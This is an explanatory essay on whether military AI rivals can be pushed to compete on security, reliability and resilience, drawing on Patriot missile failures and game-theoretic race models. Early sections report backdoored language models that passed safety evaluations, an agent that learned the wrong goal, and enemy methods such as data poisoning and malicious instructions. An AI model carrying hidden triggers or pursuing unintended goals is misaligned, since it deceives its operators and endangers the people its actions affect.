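# Making military AI rivals compete on security, reliability and resilience

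## What a race to the top means in military AI

In a race to the top, rivals gain by raising a standard. In military artificial intelligence (AI), the side with the more secure, reliable and resilient systems would have the advantage. Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence reports, pick out objects in imagery, steer drones and plan operations. Two rival militaries that buy such systems are both tempted to test less, because doing so can save months and each fears that the other will field something useful first. If one side skips its trials, the other feels pressure to skip them too, and both may end up with systems that fail more often than either would have accepted on its own. This is a race to the bottom, in which rivals gain by lowering a standard, here by dropping tests and safeguards to field systems sooner.

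### Where the terms come from

The phrases "race to the bottom" and "race to the top" go back to an argument about American corporate law. A US company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and pays fees to the state it chooses. In 1974 William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that Delaware had won this business by favoring managers over shareholders, and that other states were following it. Ralph Winter, then a Yale professor, replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked investors, who pay less for shares in a company whose home state lets managers cheat them. Low share prices make it expensive for the company to raise capital and leave it open to takeover, so its managers have a reason to choose a state with sound law. Cary and Winter were describing the same competition, but they disagreed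 about whether the people harmed by a bad rule could recognize the harm and penalize someone for it.

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel added a second mechanism, which he called the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Manufacturers built cars to meet those limits because they wanted to sell in such a large market, and then they had less reason to fight the same limits elsewhere.

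AI companies later adopted these terms. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, uses "race to the top" for the hope that competitors will copy one another's safety practices. In discussions of military AI, "race to the bottom" became prominent first. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) warned of such a race on safety. Military AI so far has no obvious counterpart to Winter's investors or Vogel's car market.

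### Security, reliability and resilience

Security is a system's resistance to deliberate attack, such as theft, tampering, poisoned training data or deceptive inputs. Reliability is how consistently a system does what its operators intend under stated conditions. Resilience is the ability of a system, or of the force using it, to keep working or recover after failure, damage or attack. A system can have any one of these properties and lack another.

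A model can look reliable and still be insecure. Researchers at Anthropic trained language models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behavior. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the backdoors survived further safety training. Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu describe the experiment in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A military that tested such a model would record good scores until an enemy supplied the trigger.

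The other two cases involve the US Army's Patriot air defense system. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed because of an arithmetic error in its own computer, which perfect security would not have prevented. In 2003 Patriot units "operated reliably" against Iraqi missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. But the wider force was not resilient, because air defense systems were so poorly linked that a battery could be "very much alone", with little to fall back on when its own picture of the sky was wrong.

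Withers, Kim and Chiu treat misalignment as a separate problem. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the objectives its developers and operators intend. Engineering improvements that help a merely weak system may make a misaligned one worse, because a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets will find them more efficiently. The CNAS paper gives a harmless example of an agent trained on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. Its training scores could not have revealed the problem, because going right and getting the coin had always produced the same score.

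### What unreliability cost the Patriot force

Patriot follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, unlike AI that learns from data. But it fired largely by itself in two wars, and investigators documented what happened.

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never engaged it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, traced the failure to a timing error. Patriot's radar followed a missile by using its speed and the time to predict where it would appear next, then searching a window around that point. The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and converted the count to a decimal in a 24-bit register, which lost a little precision. The resulting error grew with every hour since the last restart. The window drifted off the missile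 by a distance equal to this error multiplied by the missile's speed, which was about 2,000 meters a second, judging from the auditors' figures.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Drift of the search window (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot's designers expected a battery to stay in one place for only a few hours, in Europe, against Soviet aircraft, and under those conditions its timing error hardly mattered. After about 20 hours of continuous running, the error was large enough that an incoming missile fell outside the window where the radar looked for it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. AI weapons have a similar weakness. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar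 environments as a threat to military effectiveness.

Two weeks before the attack, on February 11, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. The 20-hour limit could have been calculated from this data, but according to GAO, no one did so. Officials assumed that crews did not run the system for that long. They wrote a software fix, and on February 21 they warned users against "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have cleared the error. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

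In 2003 Patriot failed in the opposite way, firing when it should not have and killing three airmen in two incidents. In the first, a British Tornado was flying home to its base in Kuwait when a battery classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. FlightGlobal reported that part of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the unit was working by itself, and its newly trained operators shot the aircraft down from 25 kilometers away. As a precaution, commanders then kept launchers on standby but left the engagement computer in automatic mode. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), radar interference later produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. In automatic mode a ready launcher fires, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

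John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, had warned of this kind of accident in a 1992 paper. By his account, the Army was overconfident after the first war and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

The shootdowns also led to the Army losing the use of Patriot. The Air Force controlled Patriot's operations, and after the F-18 shootdown it barred Patriot units from firing without specific approval, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission. Hawley wrote that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight", and that only luck kept more missiles from coming. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre, a former soldier who studies autonomous weapons, judged the loss of trust "even more catastrophic" than the incidents.

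The Defense Science Board nevertheless called the 2003 missile defense "a substantial success": Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. Some of the automation behind the accidents was also necessary, because intercepting a ballistic missile leaves too little time for manual control. The board also pointed out that the 60 or so fire units were operating among some 41,000 friendly flights, so even a very small error rate could be expected to bring down a friendly aircraft eventually. And the coalition defeated Iraq despite the accidents. Patriot is good evidence that unreliability can deprive a military of the use of its own weapon, but it is much weaker evidence about a war between equals, where the faster, less careful side might do enough damage before its own failures held it back.

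### Why Scharre rejects the term "arms race"

Scharre argues that military AI competition does not meet the usual definition of an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which is abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, driven by their rivalry. Wallace put ordinary growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent and possibly as much as 25. Scharre contrasts this with an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and much of its military use has nothing to do with weapons.

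Newer figures complicate this without overturning it. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) estimates that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023. That is fast growth, but Wallace was measuring whole defense budgets, and $9.2 billion is a very small part of those. The figures are also uncertain. The older estimate for the United States alone in 2020 is higher than the newer estimate for the whole world in 2022, so the two almost certainly use different definitions of "AI". Scharre has kept to his view. In an interview with Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget and described the contest with China as one of adoption, in which the advantage goes to the organization better able to absorb the technology.

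Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis defined in 1978 as a situation where many of the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Rivals in a security dilemma can hurt themselves by rushing, even if they don't spend much. Scharre grants that militaries have strong reasons to want robust equipment and often build it tougher than civilian equivalents. But they also tolerate accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents outside combat, nearly a third of all deaths in the force. A slow bureaucracy doesn't prevent haste at the wrong moment either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

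His clearest case of skipped testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with rotors that tilt. Its program was under schedule pressure and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. That condition led to a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The program manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

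The V-22's deadline came from a budget, however, and no foreign rival was about to field a better tiltrotor. The case shows that a military will cut tests when it is short of time. Scharre infers that fear of a rival makes it cut more, and formal models of races try to make that inference precise. He thinks that talk of a race may itself do harm by persuading each side that the other has already stopped being careful. He advised governments to avoid such talk, but Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote "speed wins" in the January 2026 strategy quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*.

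### The claim that reliability gives the edge

A race to the top can exist only if taking care gives a military an advantage over its rivals. Withers, Kim and Chiu make this case most directly, arguing that as rivals rush to field advanced AI, "the decisive edge" will go to "whoever can deploy systems they can actually rely on". Organizations now give AI systems limited data, no authority to execute decisions and no open connection to the internet. As the systems become more capable, organizations give up more by keeping those limits. A planning system is far more useful once it connects to real command networks, but a commander will connect it only if the commander trusts it. On this view, reliability is what lets a military make full use of a capable model. The Patriot case in 2003 is consistent with this argument, since the system's owners responded to failure by taking authority away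 from it. The claim in the CNAS paper is still a forecast, and no war between forces that both depend on advanced AI has tested it.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) describes five AI races between nations: to build human-level AI, to spread AI through the economy, to dominate the world market, to gain military and intelligence power, and to manage the risk of large-scale disaster. Most governments treat the last as a matter of safety alone. Jackson finds that neither the US AI Action Plan nor China's current five-year plan presents managing AI risk as a source of national advantage. He thinks it is one, because a country's net gain from AI is the benefit minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that adopts AI later but suffers less harm from it could overtake the leader.

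Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose AI costs are 5 percent lower, a figure he chose for the example. A little algebra brings out how much depends on the rest. Suppose both countries gain *b* a year from AI, the leader loses *c* a year to failures, and the rival starts *d* years late but loses only 0.95*c*. Their totals are equal at the time *t* when

(*b* − *c*)*t* = (*b* − 0.95*c*)(*t* − *d*), which gives *t* = *d*(*b* − 0.95*c*) / 0.05*c*.

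If failures cancel 90 percent of the leader's benefit, a rival that starts two years late catches up after about six and a half years. If they cancel half, catching up takes 42 years, and if they cancel a tenth, it takes about 360. So a small edge in managing risk matters a great deal where failures do great damage and hardly at all where they do little. This agrees with Jackson's conclusion that resilience becomes more important as AI risk becomes more severe.

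Jackson's argument may also fail in a short war, because his late starter wins by outlasting the leader and may not have time to do so. The argument suits a long peacetime rivalry, in which forces train, deter and occasionally fight, better than a war decided in its first few weeks.

### Why military AI is a hard case

In Winter's account, investors could see bad law and pay less for the shares. Scharre notes that militaries get little of the direct feedback that a market gives a company. Secrecy hides much of the feedback that does exist. The Defense Science Board published a summary of its Patriot inquiry but kept the full report classified. Rivals see even less. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, observed in a Hoover Institution essay that no one could tell how autonomous China's drone swarms were by watching them fly. A state that does extra testing may get no credit abroad,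 because the tested system looks the same from outside.

There are also few buyers, since one government buys nearly all the weapons sold within a country. In principle, that gives a defense ministry even more power over its suppliers than California had over carmakers. But if the ministry wants speed, suppliers have no other large customer at home who will insist on care.

Combat data are scarce, which makes it hard to be confident that a system is reliable. Patriot had never faced Scuds before 1991. It had no built-in recorder, and US commanders declined to attach portable ones for fear of shutting the system down. Israeli crews did attach them and collected the data that exposed the clock error. In 2003, Patriot engaged only nine missiles. Even if all nine engagements succeeded, a system that fails 28 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of nine successes in a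 row.

Military AI also faces an enemy who is trying to make it fail. Civilian engineers can usually describe the conditions their product will meet, but in war an opponent chooses them. Scharre's CNAS commentary lists some of the methods an enemy could use, such as poisoning training data, planting backdoors, feeding a model malicious instructions, or leaving false data in the environment for it to pick up, "like cognitive land mines". Test results can therefore become outdated as the enemy studies the system.

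### Two families of remedy

Positive incentives are rewards for safe conduct, such as a contract, bonus, prize, subsidy or access to a market. Negative incentives penalize unsafe conduct through fines, lost contracts, sanctions or suspension. A government can use either on its own suppliers without a rival's cooperation. Rewards for demonstrated reliability would give a contractor a financial reason to be careful, roughly as Winter thought investors did for managers.

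Pragmatic parameters are narrow, workable limits that rivals can each keep out of self-interest, without mutual trust or a comprehensive treaty. Kania sketched the idea in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018). She doubted that any major military would accept a ban on technology it considered strategic, or that anyone could verify one. But she thought the United States, China and Russia might adopt common testing standards, along with fail-safes or "circuit breakers" to keep automated systems under control. Her precedent was the permissive action link, a device that prevents the unauthorized arming or launch of a nuclear weapon. The United States developed it during the Cold War and later shared the technology openly, because an accidental launch by any country would endanger the others too.

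The precedent is weaker for AI than it looks. A lock on a warhead makes it safer without making it more destructive. Imbrie and Kania acknowledge in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* that cooperation on AI safety could lower the risk of accidents and miscalculation, but could also make a competitor's machine learning more reliable and help that competitor field effective weapons sooner. They recommend "selective, pragmatic" engagement, which leaves each government to work out which safety methods it can share at acceptable risk.

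## Finding out why rivals cut corners

A reward or an agreed limit does little good unless it addresses what is making the two sides careless. A military may skip a test because being first is very valuable, because the test is slow, because somebody else will suffer if the system fails, or because it cannot see what its rival is doing. Economists and political scientists separate these causes using formal models, which are invented contests with exact rules. By changing one rule at a time and working out each player's best move, they can find the conditions under which carelessness benefits a player.

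### How a race wears safety down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out one of the simplest models. In it, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI, though the same rules can also describe other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Each team has a random capability *x* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *x* − *s*, so any increase in safety lowers its score by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

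A team gets 1 if its own system works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, *µ*, sets how much ability matters compared with corner-cutting. When *µ* is small, the teams are almost equally able and whoever gives up more safety wins.

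Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. They first assume that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is ε*se*/*µ*. But it is also ε more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

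If every team can see every other team's capability, the second-best team can overtake the leader only by setting its safety level below the leader's by more than Δ, the capability gap between them. If the leader's safety level is *s*, overtaking gives the second-best team a payoff of about *s* − Δ, while losing gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore set its safety level no higher than Δ/*e*. The case where each team knows only its own capability falls between these extremes.

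| What each team knows | Safety of the winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ*/*en* | 1 − *µ*/*en* |
| Its own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nµ*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − *µ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] |

These formulas hold while *µ* is small enough that no team reaches complete safety. In the first row, the chance of disaster is zero once *µ* reaches *en*. In the second, once *µ* passes *en* − *e* + 1, the chance becomes (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ]. In the third, once *µ* passes *e*, the formula has another term, (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ].

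When two teams have enmity 1 and *µ* = 1.5, and neither knows either team's capability, both choose *s* = 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *x*/2. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages two-thirds of the maximum of 1.5, or 1. Its safety therefore averages 0.5, and the chance of disaster doubles to 50 percent. If both capabilities are public, the chance is 52 percent. The rows below change one condition at a time.

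| Case | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams instead of two | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Safety costs half as much progress | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Extra teams raise the danger because each has less chance of winning, and so has less to lose by making its own system riskier. Enmity raises it because losing hurts more. Knowledge also raises it, because when teams know their own capability, the abler ones choose to be safer, which brings the scores closer together. In the two-team example, the scores spread over a range of 1.5 when neither team knows anything about capability, but only 0.75 when each knows its own, so a team that cuts safety slightly overtakes twice as many possible rivals. When teams also know each other's capability, two that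 are nearly level both cut safety to get in front.

Each of these except enmity has exceptions. In the third row, public knowledge is slightly safer than private knowledge. Adding teams can also lower the risk when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then careless only if every team is weak. With enmity at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

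The last row is the most useful to a defense ministry. If a team loses only half as much progress for each unit of safety, the effect is the same as doubling *µ*. A ministry can influence this loss because it controls how long its own tests take. Armstrong and colleagues thought little could be done about *µ*, since technology largely determines it, and suggested steering research toward approaches where taking risks gains little. In this example, halving the progress lost to testing reduces the chance of disaster more than halving enmity does when each team knows only its own strength, and about as much when everything is public.

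### When luck decides the race

In that model the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies it to two states racing for a dangerous new military technology and adds luck. A state that leads by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62 percent of the time when *m* = 1 and 99 percent of the time when *m* = 10.

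When two states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart, but drop safety to win if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high, so in less decisive races public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. They illustrate the effect of ignorance with the first atomic bomb. American physicists worried about the test's safety but did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said he would not have helped had he known the Germans would fail.

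Much military AI probably belongs at the less decisive end of the range, since a slightly better image classifier, for example, rarely wins a war by itself. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one, because both sides then know how effort turns into results. Many military AI programs are upgrades of this kind.

### Why safer techniques can make rivals go faster

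Safety depends on research discoveries as well as on a team's choices. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that the overall risk can go up when researchers discover how to make a dangerous system safer and both sides learn of it.

In the model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each round, a state can wait, field a cautious version that it understands well, or field the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest outright, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Each state's payoff is −1 for a disaster, −*e* for losing and 0 for winning. The danger ends once either state fully masters the technology. Stafford and colleagues use the term "risk compensation" for the tendency to take more risk when safer techniques make each risky act less likely to end badly.

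For their charts, Stafford and colleagues give the cautious version a 5 percent chance of disaster, a 50 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 45 percent chance of winning. The powerful version achieves nothing only 5 percent of the time. If both states field the same version, a coin toss decides which tries first, and the other gets its turn if the first achieves nothing. In each round, a state just below full mastery has a 25 percent chance of reaching it. If two states tied at that level both field the cautious version, the chance of disaster in a round is 0.05 × 1.5, or 7.5 percent. The chance that both attempts achieve nothing and neither state advances, leading to another dangerous round, is 0.25 × 0.75², or 14 percent. The overall risk of disaster is therefore 0.075/(1 − 0.14), or 8.7 percent. The table applies the same method to the powerful version, assuming, as they do, that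 the two sides settle on the safest stable outcome open to them.

| Enmity | Disaster risk of the powerful version | Version both sides field | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | cautious | 8.7% |
| 0.3 | 15% | powerful | 15.8% |
| 0.3 | 8% | powerful | 8.4% |
| 0.6 | 22% | powerful | 23.1% |
| 0.6 | 15% | powerful | 15.8% |

At an enmity of 0.3, cutting the powerful version's risk from 22 to 15 percent nearly doubles the overall risk. With the risk at 22 percent, a state whose rival fields the cautious version loses 0.224 on average if it does the same and 0.234 if it fields the powerful version, so both hold back. At 15 percent, the average loss from fielding the powerful version falls to 0.164, and neither holds back. The powerful version's risk has to fall to about 8 percent before the contest is as safe as it was at 22 percent.

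At an enmity of 0.6, the same improvement helps because both sides were already fielding the powerful version and had no restraint left to give up. Safer techniques are therefore most likely to backfire when rivals are still being careful and most likely to help when they are not. Lower enmity never increases the overall risk in this model.

Whether a gap between rivals is safer than a tie also depends on the circumstances. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that is level can be careful. The danger comes from a laggard close enough to win, but only by fielding technology it does not understand. Stafford and colleagues find that a tie is safer than a gap when enmity is high and even the laggard's cruder technology works fairly well, but that the gap is safer when enmity is moderate, because the laggard waits.

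Stafford and colleagues also reworked the model so that a disaster harms only the side that causes it, and both findings held. This version is particularly relevant to military AI because most weapon failures hurt the force using the weapon, as Patriot's did, rather than both sides equally. During the Second World War, for example, aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people as the US military shifted rapidly from biplanes to jets. In the reworked model, a state no longer has to worry about its rival causing a disaster for everyone before it wins, but its fear of losing is still enough to make it cut corners.

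They do not conclude that safety research is harmful. They suggest waiting to share a technique until it removes most of the danger, or working first on the safety of a less powerful version that states might choose instead. With AI weapons, they worry that partial progress on safety could persuade governments to field fully autonomous ones while substantial risks remain.

### Separating the prize from the shared danger

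A state or company may race because it wants the prize, or because others will bear part of the damage if it goes wrong. These two causes need different remedies. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates them for three competing AI companies. Each company decides how much of its computing power to put into making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, and Gan defines the "hurdle" as the amount of danger a month's delay must remove before a company accepts the delay.

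For a company racing against others, the hurdle is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, *κ* is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. In Gan's main example, the first term is 0.75 percent a month and the second is 7.5 percent. A rule binding all three companies would have a hurdle of *r* alone, or 0.25 percent. Most of the difference comes from the prize, but part of it arises because each company counts only a third of the danger its own research adds.

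In that example, the racing companies have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, against 6 percent under a common rule. If arriving first no longer helped to win the prize, the chance would fall to 12 percent. If that advantage stayed but each company had to count all the danger its own research added, it would fall to 33 percent. The advantage of arriving first accounts for 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it before making companies count the danger, and 39 percent if he removes it afterward. When he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, these shares drop to 69 and 20 percent.

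The percentages are much less reliable than the separation of the two causes. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed. This made it almost certain that the prize would play a large role. A military therefore needs to measure the two causes separately. Where a failure mostly hurts the force that fielded the system, the prize has to explain most of the haste between states. Within a state, the other cause also matters, because soldiers bear the failures of systems that contractors and program offices rushed.

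Gan also finds that companies cancel out part of any safety gain by speeding up. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements he tries, the extra speed cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Risk still falls each time, unlike in the worst cases that Stafford and colleagues describe. One likely reason is that Gan's companies can speed up a little, while the states in the other model must choose between a few versions and so change their behavior all at once.

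### When restraint can hold

Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to go slower would not last, because each company would gain by speeding up again. But in his model each company chooses one speed and keeps it, so none can respond when a rival breaks the pledge. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow such responses and find that restraint can sometimes last. The two sides in their model are meant to be firms, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each side can change its speed at any moment, from 0 to a maximum of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. While the leader's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both sides face a risk of disaster that would end all their profits. A side's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. Racing means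 going at full speed, and pacing means keeping level with safety knowledge.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh represent with one number, *λ*. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both sides do better by racing than by pacing, and pacing cannot last. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last and endless racing cannot, because even a side with a racing rival gains by pausing. Between these two values, either can last, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

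In one of their examples, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and *λ* is 0.9. For every unit of present profit, two level rivals earn 0.40 each if both pace and 0.345 each if both race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, then speeds up again once the rival catches up, earns only 0.340. Both rivals would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

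Secrecy makes this worse. If each side sees only what the other has deployed, and deployment lags development, a side that secretly starts racing builds a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay before its rival can respond. If safety knowledge advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5) and the delay is a year, the side that cheats gets half a year of full-speed work ahead. In the middle range, when the danger also stays below the upper boundary however far ahead the leader gets, pacing can survive only up to a certain delay, beyond which each side does better to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside a developer could shorten the delay, but such a role is much harder to imagine inside a weapons laboratory.

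*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers a second model, in which rivals can stop racing for good. If each side sees immediately when the other stops, racing always ends. If detection is slow, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects its own stop to bring a quick response. Trust also matters, because racing to disaster is the only stable outcome if each side thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can at first encourage each side to wait for the other to stop, and it helps only once it is fast enough.

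These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge was dangerous, but the models involve different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong's model, rivals learn who is stronger and then make a single choice, with no chance to respond to each other. In the pacing models, they learn how the other side is behaving and can respond. A government might therefore do better to reveal its test procedures than its test scores.

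### Does speed bring security?

People who argue for haste in public debate usually cite national security. Abiri (2025), a law professor, challenges that argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reasoning that giving up safeguards for speed makes strategic sense only if a lead will last, safeguards slow development considerably, and getting ahead without them makes a country safer. The article is about civilian AI regulation, mainly in the United States and China, but a military that skips tests to stay ahead relies on much the same reasoning.

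Abiri rejects all three. He argues that leads do not last because AI is software and spreads quickly, citing a performance gap between US and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. He also argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that unregulated AI gives adversaries better tools for disinformation and biological weapons and, in the long run, encourages countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

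The first point is the strongest, but it only partly applies to military AI. Benchmark scores compare models, while a military advantage also depends on data, training and integration with weapons, which spread more slowly. The second rests largely on research about environmental regulation, as Abiri acknowledges. Carmakers can sell a cleaner car, but it is unclear whether anyone will pay a defense contractor for a better-tested targeting system. The third is more about AI's harms to society than failures in combat.

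The usual reply is that a side which slows alone may lose. In the most extreme version of this argument, the first country with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, could defeat any rival and even neutralize its nuclear weapons, so no country could accept coming second. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the same assumption makes racing extremely dangerous. A rival facing such a defeat would have reason to attack the leader's data centers first, and a system that powerful would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that a country can race and still be overtaken.

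Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows restraint too. Reliable verification may be enough to sustain that restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does, so promises are worthless unless something changes the rewards. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range is a trust dilemma, but a long enough delay before either side can see the other's progress turns it into something like a prisoner's dilemma.

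Slowing down alone is still not safe. When Gan has one company adopt the common rule's speed, its two rivals reduce the share of their computing power devoted to research only from 50 percent to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and that drop is about a quarter of what the same speed would achieve if it bound all three. Abiri and the advocates of speed can therefore both be right, because a race can make everyone less secure and still put the first to leave it at a disadvantage.

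### What the models leave out

Most of these models describe a single large disaster that harms everyone. Military AI is more likely to fail in smaller ways, such as missing a target or shooting down a friendly aircraft, and these failures may even benefit the other side. Fudenberg and Koh's result is discouraging here, because if the shared danger is small, fear of it will not restrain anyone. Any restraint has to come from each side's own interest in weapons that work.

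The states in Stafford's game also know exactly how likely each version is to cause a disaster. A real military may not, so it may cut a corner without realizing it. In 1991, for example, the Army did not know about Patriot's 20-hour limit.

Each side in a model is also a single decision-maker. In a real ministry, the commander who wants a system soon, the office that has to spend its budget by a deadline and the soldiers who will use the system are different people. Anyone who used a model built around rivalry to explain the V-22's skipped tests would have blamed a foreign competitor instead of a funding deadline.

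The most important thing the models omit is any competitive benefit from safety. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from performance, and in the other models caution takes time or reduces power. A race to the top requires safety to help a competitor at least some of the time. If commanders give more authority to a system they trust, as Withers, Kim and Chiu expect, part of *s* should be added to the score. If that gain were larger than the amount subtracted, every team would choose complete safety. None of the models shows whether real militaries are in that position, and their numbers for enmity, risk and the size of the prize are assumptions that nobody has measured in a defense ministry.

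### Four things to find out

The models are still useful for deciding what to investigate before choosing a remedy.

- How much is being first worth? War games and past campaigns can help show whether a lead of a few months would decide a war or only win a contract. If it would decide a war, modest rewards for careful work are unlikely to change anyone's behavior.
- How much time does a skipped test save? Program schedules should show this. If the answer is a few weeks, the test was probably not the main cause of delay. If it is a year, faster testing may achieve more than any agreement with a rival.
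- Who suffers when the system fails? The answer may be the force using it, an ally, civilians, the rival or both sides together. The contractor and the official who approved the system belong on the list too, because they often suffer least.
- What can each side see, and how soon? Seeing that a rival is nearly level can make a government hurry, while seeing promptly that it is still testing can give the government a reason to keep testing too. If neither side can see the other's conduct, each will probably assume that the other is cutting corners.

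## Choosing between rewards and penalties

The competitors in the previous models could not reward one another for care or penalize carelessness. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and his co-authors have compared rewards and penalties in several papers on AI races. They find that penalties usually work better when a shortcut is clearly dangerous, and that rewards do less harm when nobody knows how dangerous it is. How useful this is to a defense ministry depends on whether it wants to influence a domestic supplier or a rival state.

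### A race in which carelessness spreads

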